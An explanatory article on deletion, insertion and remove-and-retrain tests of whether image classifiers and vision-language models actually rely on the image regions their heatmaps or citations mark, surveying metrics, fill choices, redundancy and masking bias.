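# Deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain tests of whether a model relied on the image regions it highlights or cites

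## Highlighted regions, cited regions and what it means to rely on them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "cow". A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. Both are neural networks, typically with millions or billions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell just by reading the parameters why a particular picture led to a particular answer. One common remedy is to mark the part of the picture that mattered. Deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain tests check these marks by removing the marked part from the picture, or putting it back, and measuring the effect on the answer.

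For classifiers, the highlight is usually a heatmap that scores every pixel or patch to show how much it is meant to have mattered to the output. A separate algorithm computes the heatmap, for example by tracing gradients back through the network or by covering random parts of the image and recording how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used random covering on a photograph of several sheep in which the classifier ResNet50 had also detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

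A vision-language model can also identify image regions itself. It may write that an object is a racket because of its strings, or draw a box around the thing it is describing. A region citation is a box, mask, crop or named object that the model itself offers as evidence. Some models can also use a zoom tool to request part of the picture, which they receive as a new image before continuing. OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025) presented two models, o3 and o4-mini, that crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash does the same by writing Python code. In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, the product manager Doshi (2026) describes the model counting fingers by drawing a numbered box over each one, and credits the final answer to "pixel-perfect understanding". Doshi also reports a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks when the model can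 run code. That is decent evidence that running code helps on average, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer depended on the boxes or crops that came with it.

A heatmap may mislead because the algorithm that produced it is poor, while a region citation is part of the model's output and can be wrong like anything else the model writes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms come from research on text models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. They define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A marked region is a faithful explanation if the output depended on that region. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads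 a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether a model relied on what it highlights. As Jacovi and Goldberg say of such raters, "If they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions does not show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could reject any answer that came with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

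Human-drawn object boxes are a poor standard for judging heatmaps for the same reason. If a classifier labels a photograph "car" because it detects a road, a faithful heatmap covers the road, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that this heatmap would score badly when compared with the box around the car. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from handwritten digits. Its heatmaps for the digit 3 gave high scores to some of the blank pixels around the digit. Inverting the highest-scoring blank pixels made the classifier's score for "3" fall quickly and turned the digit into an 8. The classifier was using blank space that a human annotator would not have outlined as part of the digit.

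Researchers still have no direct way to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions and conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. They reasoned that any explanation simplifies, and that someone will always find an input on which it fails.

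### A correct box around the wrong source

Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a ripe banana and asks what colour the banana is. The model correctly answers "yellow" and draws an accurate box around the banana. But bananas are nearly always yellow, so a model given no picture could have produced the same answer from the question alone. The model can also draw the box by locating the banana, without using the colour in that region to answer the question.

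Pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, can help show whether a model answers from the picture or from habit. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open vision-language models on 493 such pictures and compared each model's internal score for the colour in the picture with its score for the object's usual colour. The colour in the picture scored higher in 58% of cases for the weakest model and 96% for the best. When the usual colour scored higher, the models' internal activations still encoded the colour in the picture about as clearly as in the other cases. A model can therefore register that a banana is blue and still answer "yellow", and a well-placed box around the banana would not reveal this. The experiment cannot show how often a model answers from habit when the banana really is yellow, because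 the picture and habit then give the same answer.

Stronger models have the same weakness. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 2.12% accuracy when counting the legs of birds with three legs and mammals with five. They mostly gave the number of legs the animal normally has, though perception may account for some of the errors, since thin legs are hard to detect.

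Models can often answer visual questions from the text alone. In an early visual question-answering dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, a figure that *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) cites from earlier work. Benchmarks have improved since then, but less than one might hope. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues withheld the images from four frontier models on six benchmarks. The models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, often while describing images they had not been given, though that ratio includes answers that were correct by chance. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports 49–60% accuracy without the image, compared with 57–94% with it.

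One explanation, from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), is that a model that ignores the image can fit the usual training objective almost as well as one that uses it. The paper also reports that access to the image raises accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. Where the gain is small, there is good reason to doubt that a model relied on the region it cites, but this isn't proof, because a model that could have answered from the wording may still have used the image.

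A model can also give a wrong answer alongside a correct box. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), models that had located the right object answered correctly in only 34.8–53.3% of cases, depending on the model and on how it had to indicate the object. Accuracy was 1.7 to 17.1 points higher when the model had located the right object, but the paper does not treat this difference as causal, since objects that are hard to find may also be hard to answer questions about.

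### Changing the region and comparing the answers

We could settle whether the model relied on the marked region by changing only that region and comparing the outputs. Let *x* be the picture, *R* the marked region, and *f*(*x*) the model's score for its original answer, such as the probability it assigns to the word "yellow". We can then make two comparisons.

- Necessity: *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*). If this difference is large, the answer loses support when the region goes and the rest stays.
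- Sufficiency: *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone). If this difference is small, the region by itself still yields the answer.

Researchers who work on text call the necessity measure "comprehensiveness". Both quantities come in degrees, and a region can score well on one and badly on the other.

Holding everything else fixed takes some care with a vision-language model. After masking, *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) asks the model the original question again at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. If the model has fetched a crop, the text it has already written must also stay fixed. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the crop with one from another part of the picture and leaves the written reasoning unchanged.

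Removed pixels must also be replaced with something, because an image cannot contain empty space. The replacement, called the fill, can be black, grey, blur, noise or generated content. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower well but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur. A grey box may also make the image off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model trained on, so the model's response may reflect the strangeness of the input.

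The tester can guard against some of this with a matched control, applying the same fill to another region of equal size and comparing the two effects. If covering the banana lowers the score by 0.30 and covering an equal patch of tablecloth lowers it by 0.28, most of the drop is not specific to the banana. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison by blurring the box around an object and, separately, parts of the picture outside that box.

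### Two stop signs

Three hypothetical models are shown a photograph of a crossroads with two stop signs and asked, "Is there a stop sign?" All three answer "yes". The first detects both signs and needs at least one of them. The second responds only to the left sign. The third ignores the picture and says "yes" because people tend to ask about things that are there. Assuming the fill works perfectly, they would answer as follows under intervention.

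| What the picture still contains | Model that needs either sign | Model that uses only the left sign | Model that ignores the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Everything except the left sign | yes | no | yes |
| Everything except the right sign | yes | yes | yes |
| Everything except both signs | no | no | yes |
| The left sign alone | yes | yes | yes |
| The right sign alone | yes | no | yes |
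| Nothing | no | no | yes |

In the necessity test, removing either sign alone does not change the answer of the model that needs at least one of them. The model that ignores the picture gives identical results, so a careless tester would conclude that the first model does not use the signs at all. The sufficiency test has a similar problem, because both models answer "yes" when shown either sign alone. Its results are informative only when compared with the answer to an emptied picture, where the two models differ. Removing both signs together also separates them.

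Cues in an image are redundant when each of them is enough for the answer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) formalizes this with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Theorists of causation know this problem well. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) applies their definitions to image models, and its definition of an explanation requires a notion of sufficient cause as well as actual cause.

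In the stop-sign case, the tester can easily see which two regions to remove together, but in general the tester does not know which regions belong together. A picture cut into 20 regions has over a million possible combinations to remove, and trying them all is rarely practical. Deletion curves avoid this search by removing regions cumulatively, in the order the heatmap ranks them. Redundancy remains a problem even if the model is retrained on the altered pictures. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not drop until all of them have been removed. Zoomed crops are redundant whenever the model also has the full picture, because each crop repeats part of it.

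Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, allow for redundancy in their scoring. If a model says it recognised a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, and an edit removes the headlights, the model may still answer "car", but its new explanation must no longer cite the headlights. Their definitions differ slightly from the ones above because they concern whether the edited scene still supports the answer, rather than what the model's computation required. They treat a failure as evidence of a gap between explanation and behaviour, but a pass means only that the edits they tried turned up no inconsistency.

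### From pixel flipping to vision-language models

Covering parts of a picture to see how a network responds goes back at least to Zeiler and Fergus in 2013, but using removal to grade an explanation began with the "pixel flipping" of Bach and colleagues in 2015. They worked with handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white, so inverting one is a natural way to destroy its information. The score for the correct digit fell fast when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero. Later that year, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, by Samek, Binder and colleagues, extended the method to colour photographs. They replaced small blocks with random pixels, most relevant first, and compared the decline in score with that from a random order. On one of their three datasets,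 heatmaps made from gradients did worse than the random order. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion curves in their current form, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* added retraining. Researchers mostly extended these tests to vision-language models in 2025 and 2026, when Liu and colleagues swapped crops, *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* masked regions, and Ding and colleagues edited the evidence.

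## Deletion and insertion curves

The necessity and sufficiency comparisons both need a region with a definite boundary. A heatmap has no such boundary, and any cut-off between marked and unmarked pixels is arbitrary. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided choosing a single cut-off by testing a series of them. Their deletion procedure works as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact picture and record its score for the answer it gives.
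2. Sort the pixels by their heatmap scores, highest first.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in that order to a constant value.
4. Run the model again and record its score for the same answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing of the picture is left.
6. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels batch by batch, again highest-ranked first, until the picture is complete. If *h*ₖ is the score after *k* of *n* equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area under either curve:

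area = (½*h*₀ + *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ₋₁ + ½*h*ₙ) / *n*

When the scores are probabilities, the area lies between 0 and 1. A low deletion area is better because it means the answer's score fell soon after the top-ranked pixels were removed. A high insertion area is better because it means a few top-ranked pixels were enough to restore the score. Deletion and insertion are roughly cumulative versions of the necessity and sufficiency tests, respectively.

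Petsiuk and colleagues use a different fill for each test. For insertion, they restore pixels onto a blur, which has no sharp edges, because a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings. The areas under the curves depend heavily on choices like these.

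On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, RISE heatmaps for the classifier ResNet50 scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, scored 0.123 and 0.677. These areas under the curves can rank heatmaps for one model, but they are a poor way to compare models. All four heatmap methods in the experiment had lower areas on the older classifier VGG16 than on ResNet50, so the same methods look better on VGG16 by deletion and worse by insertion. A less confident model would produce this pattern whatever the quality of its heatmaps, because its curves are lower throughout.

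### An example with five regions

Suppose we divide a picture into five equal regions and the model gives its answer a score of 0.90. Three heatmaps rank the regions differently, and deletion produces the following scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
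| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Heatmap C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

For heatmap A the sum is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.33. Heatmap A scores better than heatmap B, as it should, because the two regions B ranks highest barely matter.

All three curves fall by 0.80 in total, so their areas differ only because the losses come at different steps. Rearranging the formula shows that the area equals the final score plus the sum of each step's loss multiplied by (*k* − ½)/*n*, where *k* is the step number. With five regions, a loss of 0.40 adds 0.04 to the area at the first step and 0.20 at the third. This difference of 0.16 accounts for most of the gap between A and B.

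Heatmap C has the same area under the curve as A, even though the region C ranks highest hardly affects the model's score and the region it ranks second accounts for nearly all of it. Someone who looked only at the hottest spot would be misled by C but not by A. The area doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to publish the curves as well. The area also reflects only the score for the original answer, so it doesn't show whether the model became unsure or switched confidently to another answer.

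When an image contains redundant cues, the same heatmap can score well on insertion and badly on deletion. The earlier model needs only one of two stop signs to give its answer. If a heatmap ranks one sign first and the other last, it scores very well on insertion, because adding the first sign restores the answer at once. It scores very badly on deletion, because the model keeps giving the same answer until the last region is removed. A heatmap that ranks both signs at the top does well on both tests.

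### Deletion or insertion, and how far to go

Some researchers trust deletion more than insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine the area under both curves, and that the images at those steps are close to the original in deletion but close to the fill in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes the same argument and adds that sharp heatmaps do better at deletion, while spread-out ones do better at insertion because they bring back more secondary information early.

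Both papers also propose their own heatmap methods, which benefit from the preference for deletion. In the first paper's insertion results on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, RISE scored 0.546 on one classifier, while the paper's own method reached 0.370 at best. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that RISE does well at insertion and that its own method dominates deletion. The argument about closeness to the real picture still seems right for the early steps, but it fails for the later ones because a full deletion curve ends on a blank image, which is about as far from a photograph as insertion's starting point.

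*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies delete or insert every pixel, but that some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Stopping early puts more weight on the regions a reader would notice. However, the experimenter must choose where to stop, and areas under curves with different stopping points are not comparable.

### Only the ranking counts

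Both procedures use the heatmap only to rank the pixels, so the sizes of its scores don't affect the result. If heatmap A scored its five regions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, its area would be 0.33. Changing the 5 to 100 would leave the area at 0.33, although the map would then show a single bright spot instead of a gradual decline.

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) took one heatmap for a bird photograph and stretched its scores by different amounts without changing their order. The four resulting maps look quite different but have identical areas under the deletion and insertion curves, because both tests use only the order of the scores. A viewer would conclude from the sharpest map that the model relied on one small patch, but from the flattest that it used most of the bird.

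They propose three more measures, which use the scores themselves. Deletion correlation removes regions in the usual order and correlates each region's heatmap score with the drop its removal causes. Insertion correlation does the same with the gains from adding regions. Sparsity rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then divides the highest by the average. It measures how concentrated the map is, without running the model.

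On a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart, RISE had the highest deletion correlation of the methods tested, 0.57, but one of the worst areas under the deletion curve. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the best area but a correlation of only 0.35. So a method can order the regions well without scoring them in proportion to their effects, or score them roughly in proportion without ordering them well. Insertion correlations were close to zero for nearly all methods, which Gomez and colleagues attribute to nobody having designed heatmaps to give proportional scores. They also leave open whether such scores would help users.

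### Removing the least important regions first

A tester can also remove the lowest-ranked regions first. The score should then stay high, so a larger area under the curve is better. With the same fill, this test produces the same images as insertion, but in reverse order. For example, removing the bottom three of five regions leaves the same image as restoring the top two.

The choice of order affects the results. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked five heatmap methods and a random ordering under 40 setups that differed in the fill, the classifier and the number of regions (25 to 5,000). Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. They point out that anyone promoting a method could choose a setup in which it ranks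 first.

Their explanation turns on how a random order performs. Call its average area *R*. If the fill is so disruptive that removing random regions quickly destroys the answer, *R* is low, and a good heatmap has little room to make the score fall faster. If the fill is gentle, *R* is high, and a good heatmap has little room to keep the score up for longer. The largest possible improvement over random is *R* when the most important regions go first and 1 − *R* when the least important go first. (Blücher and colleagues also use *R* to judge how reliable a fill is.) They propose adding the two improvements together, and *R* then cancels:

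combined score = (least-first area − *R*) + (*R* − most-first area) = least-first area − most-first area

In the invented example, suppose removing heatmap A's regions in reverse order gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. The area is 0.73, and the combined score is 0.73 − 0.33 = 0.40. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a perfect ranking could approach 1 with any fill.

With the combined score, the 40 setups gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the table. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across setups was 0.0005 with the combined score, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate improvements. Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but later work ignored it.

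This is good evidence that the combined score is more repeatable, and there is little reason to report only one removal order when both are available. But repeatability is limited evidence of faithfulness, because all 40 setups measure how a classifier responds to altered pictures, and they could agree while sharing an error.

### Curves for generated text

A classifier gives a single score to track, but a vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written. Petsiuk and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 for a model that captioned photographs. To make a heatmap for the word "carriage", they kept the preceding words of the caption fixed and measured the probability of "carriage" as they masked parts of the picture.

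Recent tests extend the idea to whole answers. The model first answers the question with the intact picture, and the tester freezes that text. The tester then alters some patches of the picture, runs the altered picture through the model, feeds in the frozen answer and reads off the probability the model gives to each of its tokens. For an answer with *T* tokens, the usual score is

*f*(*x*) = exp[ (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, question, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) ]

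which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose the answer is "a clay court" and its three words have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The score is 0.71. If blurring the ground takes "clay" from 0.5 to 0.05, the score falls to 0.33. In a response of 100 tokens, the same tenfold loss on one word would lower the score by only about 2%, so a long response can bury the word that mattered.

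The test has to alter the pixels. A vision-language model converts the picture into internal vectors, one per patch. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* that these vectors pick up information from neighbouring patches and from the whole picture. Erasing a patch's vector after this mixing could leave traces of the patch in the other vectors.

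Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, ran deletion and insertion on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. GLIMPSE is a heatmap method that combines the model's attention weights with gradients. Shen rescaled the average log-probability of the response so that the fully blurred picture scored 0 and the intact picture scored 1, then measured the area over the first 5%, 15% and 30% of patches. Shen also tested heatmaps made by people for the same questions, and TMME, an earlier method in the same family as GLIMPSE. Shen restricted TMME to the model's last 12 layers because it did badly when it used all of them. The table gives the results at 5% and 30%.

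| Heatmap | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| People | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE beat every other computed heatmap at every budget, and the human heatmaps beat GLIMPSE, even though the people had no access to the model and the algorithms had full access. This shows that better rankings of the patches exist than any of these algorithms found, but not that human attention is a faithful account of how the model works. Part of the human lead at insertion may come from the shape of the maps. Shen averaged the maps of at least three people for each question, which would tend to spread them out, and spread-out maps do well at insertion.

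Liang and colleagues score single words that name objects in a caption, such as "umbrella", instead of whole responses. They keep the preceding text fixed and measure how far the word's log-probability falls when they remove the top 10%, 20% or 30% of pixels. They also measure how far it rises when they start with every pixel replaced and restore only those top pixels. Their heatmap method treats each patch's internal vector as if the model were about to produce the word from it. It then averages the results over several resized copies of the image and subtracts patterns that come from earlier words.

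On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, removing the new method's top 10% lowered the word's log-probability by 1.205, leaving about 30% of its original probability. Removing the top 10% chosen by TAM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, lowered it by 0.942, leaving about 39%. For insertion, the new method's lead depended on the budget, falling from 0.209 at 10% to 0.033 at 30%.

Liang and colleagues defend small budgets with a first-order approximation. If the change to the picture is small enough, the change in score depends only on the gradient, and large masks and saturation don't yet affect it. Covering a tenth of a photograph is not a small change in that sense. The approximation is a fair reason to stop early, but it can't guarantee that a 10% test avoids the problems of a full one.

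In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the most elaborate protocol. They have the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL write out its reasoning for up to 2,048 tokens, then freeze the whole trace, including the reasoning. They divide the image patches into 20 groups by heatmap score, blur or restore one group at a time, and rescore the trace after each step. Their method, VTRACE, follows each patch's influence on the answer through every chain of intermediate words. On the MMStar benchmark, with only the picture altered, VTRACE scored 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion, compared with 0.563 and 0.384 for the next best method. Across six benchmarks, the average improvements were 6.8% for insertion and 9.3% for deletion.

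VTRACE also led when Yuan and colleagues split the answers into correct and incorrect ones. Including incorrect answers is sensible, because a heatmap can accurately show what the model relied on even when its answer is wrong. They also report a score that penalises mismatches between a group's share of the total heatmap score and its share of the effect, which partly answers the complaint that only the ranking counts.

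Two details of Yuan and colleagues' scoring deserve some suspicion. They expect the curves to move in one direction, so they replace each deletion score with the lowest so far and each insertion score with the highest so far. They would record deletion scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.20 as 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, hiding the rise to 0.60. They also change negative values to zero. Shen's table contains a heatmap whose top patches made the response less likely than it was with everything blurred, and this rule would have changed its negative value to zero.

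The rescaling that both papers use is a bigger problem when the question is whether a model relied on the picture at all. After rescaling, the deletion curve falls from 1 to 0 by construction. Suppose a frozen answer scores 0.80 with the picture and 0.78 with the picture fully blurred, as might happen when the wording of the question gives the answer away. The rescaled curve still runs from 1 to 0, and a heatmap can get an excellent area for ordering patches that hardly mattered. Reporting the unscaled scores at the two ends, which are already needed for the rescaling, would reveal this.

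### What frozen text hides

Scoring every altered image against the same fixed answer keeps random variation in the model's writing from affecting the comparison. But this measures support for that particular text, and most people want to know what the model would have answered given the altered image.

The curve and the answer don't always change together. After an alteration, the model might replace "a clay court" with "it looks like clay", so the frozen wording becomes less probable while the answer stays the same. Or the probability of "yes" might fall from 0.52 to 0.48, which barely moves the curve but reverses the answer.

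Written reasoning makes the gap wider. Suppose the model wrote, "The sign is red and octagonal, so it is a stop sign." The tester blurs the sign and feeds the same sentence back. The model can now predict "stop" from the words "red and octagonal" without using the image. Blurring should mainly affect the predictions of "red" and "octagonal", where the information first entered the text. A tester who scored only the final answer could conclude that the sign didn't matter. Yuan and colleagues describe this effect, in which the final answer depends strongly on the reasoning and only weakly on the image patches behind it. It is one reason they trace influence through the intermediate words. When they removed that part of their method, the insertion score with only the picture altered fell from 0.631 to 0.578.

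If the model answered again from the altered picture, it might not write "red and octagonal". It might write that the sign is unreadable, or infer a stop sign from the white line on the road. A frozen trace tests whether the picture supported each word given the words before it, while a fresh answer tests whether the region affected the outcome. Fresh answers, which *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* uses, are noisier, and they require repeated sampling and a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. They are still more direct evidence for a claim such as "the model relied on this region for its answer", and a tester who has already prepared the altered pictures could collect both measurements.

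### Heatmaps trained on the test

If a good heatmap is one with a low deletion area and a high insertion area, heatmaps can be optimised for those scores directly. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) added differentiable versions of both scores to a training objective. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) go further and train a network solely to produce heatmaps that score well on both measures.

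Ra-NEM, a method from Møller and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that reads the classifier's internal activations and scores each pixel. During training, the method picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest with a fill and checks how much probability the classifier still gives to its original category. Because *k* varies, the network has to learn an ordering that works at every point on the curve. Selecting the top *k* is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores before sorting and uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradients.

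Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on four classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, scoring each method by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it trailed RISE by 0.139. They suspect this happens because Ra-NEM predicts a heatmap in one pass, without checking it against the classifier for that picture. The single pass also makes it fast, at about 0.004 seconds per picture, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

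It is unclear whether the better score means a more faithful heatmap. The areas measure real effects on the real classifier, so a network that learns to predict them has learned something about how the classifier behaves, but that behaviour may be specific to pictures with parts blacked out. Petsiuk and colleagues had already warned that masking pixels independently can cause large swings in a model's confidence, and they used smooth masks to avoid this. An optimiser that can rank every pixel separately can find such swings, and exploiting them would improve its score.

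Ra-NEM's own results give some support to the worry. On the ConvNeXt classifier, its lead over RISE depended heavily on the fill, at 0.199 with black, 0.163 with noise and 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM trained on those same three fills, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one.

The additional checks are weaker evidence than they appear. Ra-NEM needed to black out only 17% of the input to change ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24% for RISE, but this is another removal test that uses one of the fills from training. Møller and colleagues also randomised the classifier's weights and found that the heatmaps changed almost completely. They take this as a sign that Ra-NEM depends on the classifier's workings and hasn't simply learned to outline objects. But Ra-NEM receives the image only through the classifier's activations, so a network that had learned to outline objects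 from those activations would also fail once they were scrambled.

Results from Blücher and colleagues suggest that using the same fill as the test explains only part of the advantage of removal-based heatmaps. They computed Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions, and tested them with a simple inpainting fill. Shapley values computed with the same fill had a combined score of 0.47. Those computed with a plain average colour scored 0.40, still ahead of the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation. However, Shapley values don't directly optimise the areas under the curves, so a heatmap that does could gain more from matching the fill.

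A single ranking cannot always give the best set of regions at every size, because the best *k* regions need not include the best *k* − 1. If only one region of a stop sign may stay visible, the red border might be the most useful. If two may stay, the two halves of the word "STOP" might do better, although neither half is much use alone. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area finds the best set at every size, but only by assuming that such cases do not occur, and they concede that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models. Where it fails, even the ranking with the best possible area is a compromise between different set sizes.

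Ra-NEM is probably better than RISE at predicting which pixels affect the output of ConvNeXt or ResNet50 when they are replaced with a fill used in Ra-NEM's training. Calling it more faithful would require a test it was not trained for. The easiest would be to repeat the comparison with a fill not used in its training.

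## Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

Covering parts of a photograph with black squares removes the information beneath them, and it also makes the photograph unlike nearly all of the model's training images. A fall in the model's score is therefore hard to interpret, because either change could have caused it.

1. Masking a region removes the information in it.
2. Masking also makes the picture off-distribution.
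3. Either change can lower the model's score for its original answer.
4. So a lower score alone doesn't show that the model was using the information in the region.

The first two steps need little argument when the fill is black, grey or noise. The third is an empirical claim about particular models, and it holds much better for some than for others. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) was an early paper to warn that altered images can trigger responses a network would almost never produce in normal use. It added that plain colours and noise do this more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* gave this confound as its reason for retraining models on masked images.

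Masking can also make an important region look unimportant. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, imagine a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. If a tester blacks out part of a black cat, that part stays black, and the picture may contain more black than before. The score for "black cat" might stay the same or even rise, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the fur didn't matter. The fill's pixel values can count as evidence just as the original ones did.

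Zhu and colleagues also object in principle to judging a model by its behaviour on masked images. They argue that training prepares a model only for data like its training data, so its responses to half-blackened photographs are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. This objection seems too strong, since every test of reliance has to alter the image somehow, and some models cope with black patches quite well.

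### Mazes and crossword puzzles

The best evidence for the third step comes from comparing two kinds of classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole pixel grid, so every pixel must have a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and combines information across the tokens. It can work with any number of tokens, so a tester can drop the tokens for the removed patches before the model combines them.

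Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared two networks of similar size, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. With different sets of patches removed from a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. The transformer classified it as a flatworm twice and a sea slug once.

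The same thing happened across the dataset when Jain and colleagues blacked out half the patches at random. The ResNet's predictions became concentrated in a few categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the categories. The researchers call this systematic shift missingness bias. The ResNet seems to have been classifying the pattern of black squares.

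They also removed the least salient patches first, mostly background. If lost information were the main cause of the errors, the predictions should have changed little at first, but the ResNet's changed quickly. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, whereas the transformer's tended to be close to them. The salience ranking was only a rough guide, so some of the low-ranked patches may have mattered, but that would hardly explain predictions such as "crossword puzzle".

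The bias was much the same when the fill was the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel. It was smaller with blur, but people could still roughly make out what a fully blurred photograph showed, so blur had removed less information. Very large patches also reduced the bias. Several other convolutional networks behaved like the ResNet.

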